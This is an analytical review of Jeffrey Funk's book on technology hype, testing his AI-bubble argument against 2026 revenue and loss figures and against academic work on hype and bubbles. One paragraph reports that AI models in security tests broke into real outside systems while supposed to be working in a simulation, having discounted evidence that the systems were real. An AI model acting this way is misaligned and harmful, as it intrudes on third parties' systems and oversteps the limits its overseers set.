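Funk argues that AI is unreliable, so customers will not pay what it costs, and investors will therefore lose their money. Any one of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right. In Paul Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman that AI was "probably a bubble" but that he also expected it to raise productivity significantly.

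### Has the technology improved?

AI has improved quickly, and Funk's view that progress is slow is now out of date. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes this use of AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

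In their February article, Funk and Smith repeated their earlier statement that computers cannot make long-range plans. Yet in security tests, Anthropic's models have broken into real outside systems, which normally takes a long series of dependent steps. The company disclosed the break-ins to investors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

The break-ins also give Funk some support on reliability. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. AI tools also still make everyday errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that they may be hallucinating less, but their wrong answers are now more polished and harder to catch.

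On El Podcast's *AI*, Funk called hallucinations a built-in feature of language models. Even if he is right, a model that makes mistakes can be worth paying for when its work is easy to check. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a patient cannot easily check medical advice. This may be why programming became such a good market for AI.

The effect on productivity is less clear. Funk cites a survey, reported in January 2026, in which two-thirds of staff outside management said AI saved them less than two hours a week or no time, while more than 40 per cent of executives said it saved them over eight hours. These are people's own estimates and predate the newest models, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on what executives say about AI.

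### Do AI companies earn money?

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in its S-1, the document a company files with the American regulator before an IPO. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the charge reflects the increase in the notes' value as the company's value rose. The operating loss was $693 million.

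OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from what it tells investors and what journalists learn. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives both companies' results for the third quarter of 2026. The older OpenAI figures in this table are Funk's.

| Company and period | Revenue | Loss | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | about $5 billion | $2.35 |
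| OpenAI, first half of 2025 | $4.3 billion | $7.8 billion | $2.81 |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $2.51 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $2.09 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.81 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion | $1.04 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $1.03 |

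The comparison is rough. OpenAI's losses for 2026 are adjusted figures, which usually leave out some costs, such as pay in shares, while Anthropic's are unadjusted. By its own adjusted measure, Anthropic made a profit, with a margin of 19 per cent in the second quarter and 15 per cent in the third. Anthropic also counts everything it sells through cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales, so the real gap in revenue is smaller than it looks.

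OpenAI still fits Funk's description. Aggressive price cuts helped its revenue grow by almost half, but it lost more in the third quarter than in the second. Although it spent less per dollar of revenue than before, it was losing more than twice as much in a single quarter as in all of 2024.

In June 2026 Funk repeated a claim that OpenAI lost $1.69 for every dollar of revenue and that Anthropic's losses were similar. He was wrong about Anthropic, which lost about four cents per dollar in the first half of 2026. The claim would have been about right a year earlier, when Anthropic lost about $1.80 per dollar. The argument that more customers mean bigger losses is also wrong for Anthropic, because its revenue grew 14-fold while its operating loss shrank by two-thirds. Its operations also brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

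Funk's question about first customers helps explain the difference. Anthropic concentrated on businesses and sold them coding tools, while OpenAI built a product for the general public, as Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Programmers had a lot to gain from AI, and their employers could afford it. OpenAI has since shifted toward businesses too, and its president says they now provide most of its revenue.

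Anthropic's position has weaknesses, however. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. The company expects its losses to continue.

### Will the investment pay?

A company that covers its running costs can still be a bad investment at a high enough price. Anthropic went public in November 2026 valued at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its growth had already slowed, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or almost twelve years of revenue at the same rate. It had $131 billion in hand, so most of the rest will have to come from future customers or investors.

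The money going into data centres and other AI infrastructure is a separate matter, because much of it comes from the big technology companies. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) cites some estimates as high as $800 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. AI revenue has to keep growing fast for a long time to justify the spending, but the gap does not prove that the spending is excessive, since other companies also use the data centres and the buildings last for many years.

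Gary Gensler, an MIT economist who used to head the American stock market regulator, thinks the spending has gone too far. "It's already a bubble," he told CNN shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. Wildeford takes the opposite view in *AI is probably not a bubble*, citing how fast OpenAI's sales have grown. Its annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's sales projected over a year, rose from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had reached about $50 billion.

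Wildeford's figures are strong evidence that people want AI, but they don't show whether OpenAI's investors will get their money back, because OpenAI made these sales at a loss. Anthropic's results are better evidence, since its customers already pay nearly the full cost of running the business. It is uncertain whether they will keep buying more. Landymore reports that high bills have led many businesses to limit their spending or use cheaper Chinese models for part of the work. If such competition pushes prices down faster than costs, the people who paid for the data centres could lose money even if AI keeps improving.

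## Reviews of the book and the wider dispute about hype

The book has had few independent reviews. The main one is the five-page *Jeffrey Funk. Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* (2026, pages NP53 to NP57) by Yuliya Snihur, a management scholar who also studies hype. It appeared in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, an academic journal about organisations, twenty months after the book, according to the Academy of Management's *ASQ June 2026 Table of Contents* (2026).

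Most of the published praise comes from endorsements, which publishers choose to help sell a book. Harriman House printed praise for Funk from nine people, seven of them professors. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science and society, praises him for uncovering weaknesses behind the jargon of the "so-called innovation economy". Rasmus Koss Hartmann of Copenhagen Business School enjoys "a savage attack on the tech sector". Scott Anthony of Dartmouth's business school recommends the book to entrepreneurs who want to turn hype into reality. Kalle Lyytinen, a professor of management design, thinks it has ample evidence of a growing gap between startups' talk and their performance. Lyytinen blames an oversupply of cheap money, whereas Funk puts more weight on a shortage of breakthrough technologies. The most measured endorsement is from Michael Cusumano of MIT, who calls the book a thought-provoking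 review of technology fads on a newer page for it and says people "often exaggerate" what innovations are worth.

Two of the endorsers have closer ties to Funk. Gary Smith, who calls the book "wonderful", often writes articles with him. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, later interviewed Funk about the book for New Books in Economic and Business History. They discussed its main ideas and then recent bubbles, including a "likely current bubble" in generative AI.

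On Your Money with Michelle Martin, Funk talked about the myth of the genius founder and what investors can learn from past bubbles. He told El Podcast that the AI boom is the biggest bubble in history and warned that its collapse could do more damage than the 2008 financial crisis. The hosts' summaries are friendly, so they are better evidence that people are interested in Funk's argument than that it holds up to criticism. The more serious objections come from people who study hype or invest in technology.

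### Whether hype does any good

Funk thinks hype wastes money and talent by drawing both to weak technologies. In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) group him with Vinsel and other critics who want to curb hype altogether, a position they call "reductive and infeasible". They argue that nobody can prove a claim about a radically new technology when it is made, but investors and customers still have to decide whether to pay for the technology. Without a promise to unite them, it may never get far enough for anyone to find out whether the claim was true.

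Pollock and Williams therefore define hype differently from Funk, who treats running ahead of the evidence as a fault. They define it as deliberately using promises that nobody can check yet to attract attention and raise expectations. They want researchers to study the effects of these promises without assuming that they will turn out to be true or false. They borrow this rule from sociologists of science, who try to explain accepted and rejected theories in the same way. Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) propose a separate research programme in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, but they also regard hype as a central force in how people imagine new technology.

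The main example in *After Hype* is Juvo, a startup founded in 2014. It used records of how people topped up their mobile phones to give them a financial identity, which could help them get credit and other services. Juvo claimed this could add $250 billion to the world economy. But the company did not fit any existing market category, so industry analysts, who advise businesses on which technology to buy, might overlook it. Juvo hired specialists in dealing with analysts, and together they invented a category called "Financial Identity as a Service". The analysts accepted it, *Forbes* wrote about it, and companies such as Mastercard began helping to build the market.

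The example shows how a story becomes credible, but not whether the story was right. Funk could reply with the questions from his 2019 article and ask whether Juvo's customers were satisfied and whether the company was solvent, which press coverage alone does not establish.

The two sides also disagree about the experts. Pollock and Williams spent more than a decade observing meetings between technology companies and industry analysts, and found that analysts often challenge a company's claims, ask for evidence and look for real customers. The best-known analyst firm, Gartner, publishes a "hype cycle", a chart that places each technology on a curve of rising and falling expectations. Pollock and Williams suggest that such tools make booms and busts less severe.

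Their evidence for this is thin. Gartner says one of its analysts predicted the dot-com crash in a 1998 chart, but it made that claim after the crash, which the chart did not prevent. Another reason for doubt is that Funk's 2019 article lists consultants among the people who profit from hype. Analysts earn most of their money from technology buyers, so they have a reason to be accurate. But technology sellers now employ around 10,000 people, full-time or part-time, to manage relations with analysts. Pollock and Williams themselves report that sellers learn to fit their claims to the analysts' criteria, which creates more hype.

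It is also doubtful that Funk wants to abolish hype. The 2019 article that Pollock and Williams cite as evidence is a call for people to check the claims, much as a good analyst would. Like Funk, they reject the common academic view that people can separate hype from substance only in hindsight, but the two sides disagree about who can do so earlier. Pollock and Williams look to professionals, while according to the jacket of Funk's book, readers can be "a far better judge" of new technologies than industry experts.

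### What happens after the excitement

Snihur, who reviewed Funk's book, also co-wrote *Hype in entrepreneurial settings* (Garud, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), which divides hype into stages. First, entrepreneurs describe a venture in exciting terms without proof that it will work, and sometimes because they have none. If the vision spreads quickly, momentum builds and expectations become unrealistic. When the venture fails to meet them, momentum reverses, and the technology or business model may get a bad reputation. Entrepreneurs may later revive it.

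Most of this is compatible with the loop Funk took from Robert Shiller. The revival is the useful addition for an investor, because a technology can improve after the public has given up on it. In AI, for example, the excitement about expert systems when Funk was a doctoral student ended in disappointment decades before ChatGPT. But Garud and colleagues offer a framework rather than a measurement, and they note that not every case goes through all the stages, so an investor cannot count on either a revival or a crash.

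Their article introduces a special issue of the *Journal of Business Venturing*. The original invitation to contributors, the Academy of Management's *Special Issue of JBV on Hype and Entrepreneurship* (2022), was closer to Funk's view. It warned that hype attracts resources "that can easily be depleted", with cryptocurrency as its example, and that hype raises moral issues.

Research in the same journal also supports Funk's complaint about pressure to grow. In *When hype collides with morality* (2025), Hampel and Dalpiaz found that pursuing "growth at all costs" is risky for a startup that is already hyped, because it can stir up hostile excitement among employees and encourage an arrogant culture that tolerates reckless behaviour. The entrepreneur in their case study later recast the company's story as one of "virtuous growth", so the trouble may come more from the goal hype serves than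 from hype itself.

Investors do not believe every bold claim, either. EIX's *Hype* (2025), a summary of a study of AI startups, reports that the same kind of claim can sound visionary from one company and delusional from another. This partly answers the concern that Funk makes investors look gullible, though investors can still find a false claim convincing.

### Bubbles that leave something useful behind

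Byrne Hobart argues that the right bubble can do a lot of good. He first made this argument in an essay for a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in the question, and later in the book *Boom* (2024), written with Tobias Huber. A big project needs many people to commit before anyone knows whether it will work. In the essay, Hobart describes a bubble as an irrational shared belief in a better future, and says it gets people to commit at the same time. Other entrepreneurs also learn from high share prices that something important is happening and that there are related businesses to build.

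One of his examples is the iPhone. An early demonstration of its touch screen used a projector and a contraption the size of a table. Hobart thinks Apple's secrecy protected the team from well-informed outsiders who would have told them it could not be done. This is a good example of stubborn belief, but not of a financial bubble, since Hobart himself says it did not show up in share prices. His better example is the telecoms bubble of the 1990s, which left behind cheap fibre-optic cable that later made YouTube more viable.

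Ben Thompson makes a similar argument about AI in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*. He thinks the bubble will "almost certainly" burst, with a recession and many bankruptcies, but can still have real benefits. He starts from Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), which describes similar crashes in earlier technological revolutions.

None of this helps the people who paid for the fibre, so someone can agree with Hobart about the benefits to society and still follow Funk's advice not to buy the shares. The objection matters more for Funk's claim that hype wastes money, and he could answer it from his published work in two ways. He could say that many startups spent heavily on discounts, such as cheap taxi rides in 2016, which are no use to later companies. This answer is weaker for AI spending because much of it goes into data centres, although chips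 go out of date much faster than fibre. Funk could also say that there are cheaper ways to pay for new technology, such as the tax credits and matching grants for corporate research that he proposed in 2021.

Hobart could respond that a tax credit does not inspire anyone to spend years on something that seems impossible. Settling the dispute would require an estimate of what the same money and people would have achieved elsewhere. Hobart does not give one in his essay, and Funk mostly suggests possibilities in his articles, such as using ride-hailing data to plan better bus routes.

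Hobart also raises a problem with picking winning companies by studying their economics. An optimist who bought Amazon shares in 2000 would eventually have done well, but partly by luck, because nobody then imagined how much of the company's value would come from cloud computing. An investor who asks Funk's questions about a product's costs and first customers cannot learn much about a business the company has not thought of yet.

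### Picking examples and comparing cases

Funk mostly illustrates his warning signs with technologies he chose himself, such as virtual reality headsets and delivery drones. But a feature that appears in every bubble is no warning if it appears just as often in technologies that never had one. Goldfarb and Kirsch explain this problem with racehorses. Every winner of the Triple Crown, a set of three American races, might have eaten more oats than vegetables, but a breeder would learn nothing from this if the losers ate the same.

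They therefore studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, some of which led to bubbles and some of which did not. (The publisher's description of Goldfarb and Kirsch's book gives the number as 88, over 150 years.) They used old newspapers to find out what people believed at the time, and reconstructed some share prices that no database covered. They concluded that four conditions together make a bubble more likely:

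- Nobody knows how companies will make money from the technology, or which companies will do so.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on the technology. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* gives the example of Tesla, a more exciting bet on electric cars than General Motors.
- A story about the technology leads many people to expect the same future. A spectacular event, such as Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic, can help it spread.
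- Many of the investors are new to the business.

The early telephone met some of these conditions but not all. In 1879 it was still unclear how anyone would make money from it, and Goldfarb and Kirsch report that shares in Alexander Graham Bell's company with a face value of $100 sold for $50. A few months later, after the company had settled a dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, the last batch sold for $600. But few novices could take part, because the company placed its shares privately and even the smaller shareholders held an average of more than $1,100 in stock at face value, about three years' pay for an American worker. Goldfarb and Kirsch say they cannot tell from their sources whether the rise was a bubble, since investors may simply have been rewarding the company for removing a serious threat.

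By contrast, many investors in the dot-com boom were beginners, including some of the professionals. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10 per cent of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 per cent by 2000.

The method has its own weakness, because two of Goldfarb and Kirsch's four causes are part of their definition of a bubble. They call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices were investing and there was an identifiable story, so every bubble they identify will have both. The fairer test is whether the four causes also predict booms and busts in general, which Goldfarb and Kirsch say would be enough for practical purposes.

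Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition allows for reasonable bets that went wrong, in which investors had good reasons to pay a high price but the technology then disappointed them. Capitalism needs such experiments, and some of them will fail. Funk tends to overlook this. He judges a bubble by whether later earnings justified the investment, so he can easily count a sensible experiment as waste.

Funk's approach leads an investor to examine the product and its costs, while Goldfarb and Kirsch's leads an investor to ask what anyone can know about future profits and who is buying. Anthropic's IPO, for example, did not change what its models cost to run, but it gave the public a new way to invest directly in AI, which made a bubble more likely under Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions.

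Funk could reply that, besides examples, he uses Jay Ritter's figures for technology IPOs in general and his own count of 73 unicorns, which included the profitable ones. These are good evidence about losses, but they do not test whether his warning signs can separate good technologies from bad ones. Starlink grew despite slow gains in speed, which is a reason for caution about those signs. His course in Singapore came closest to testing them. He chose the technologies for it before he knew how they would turn out, as Goldfarb and Kirsch's racehorse example calls for, but he tracked technical progress, not whether investors made money.
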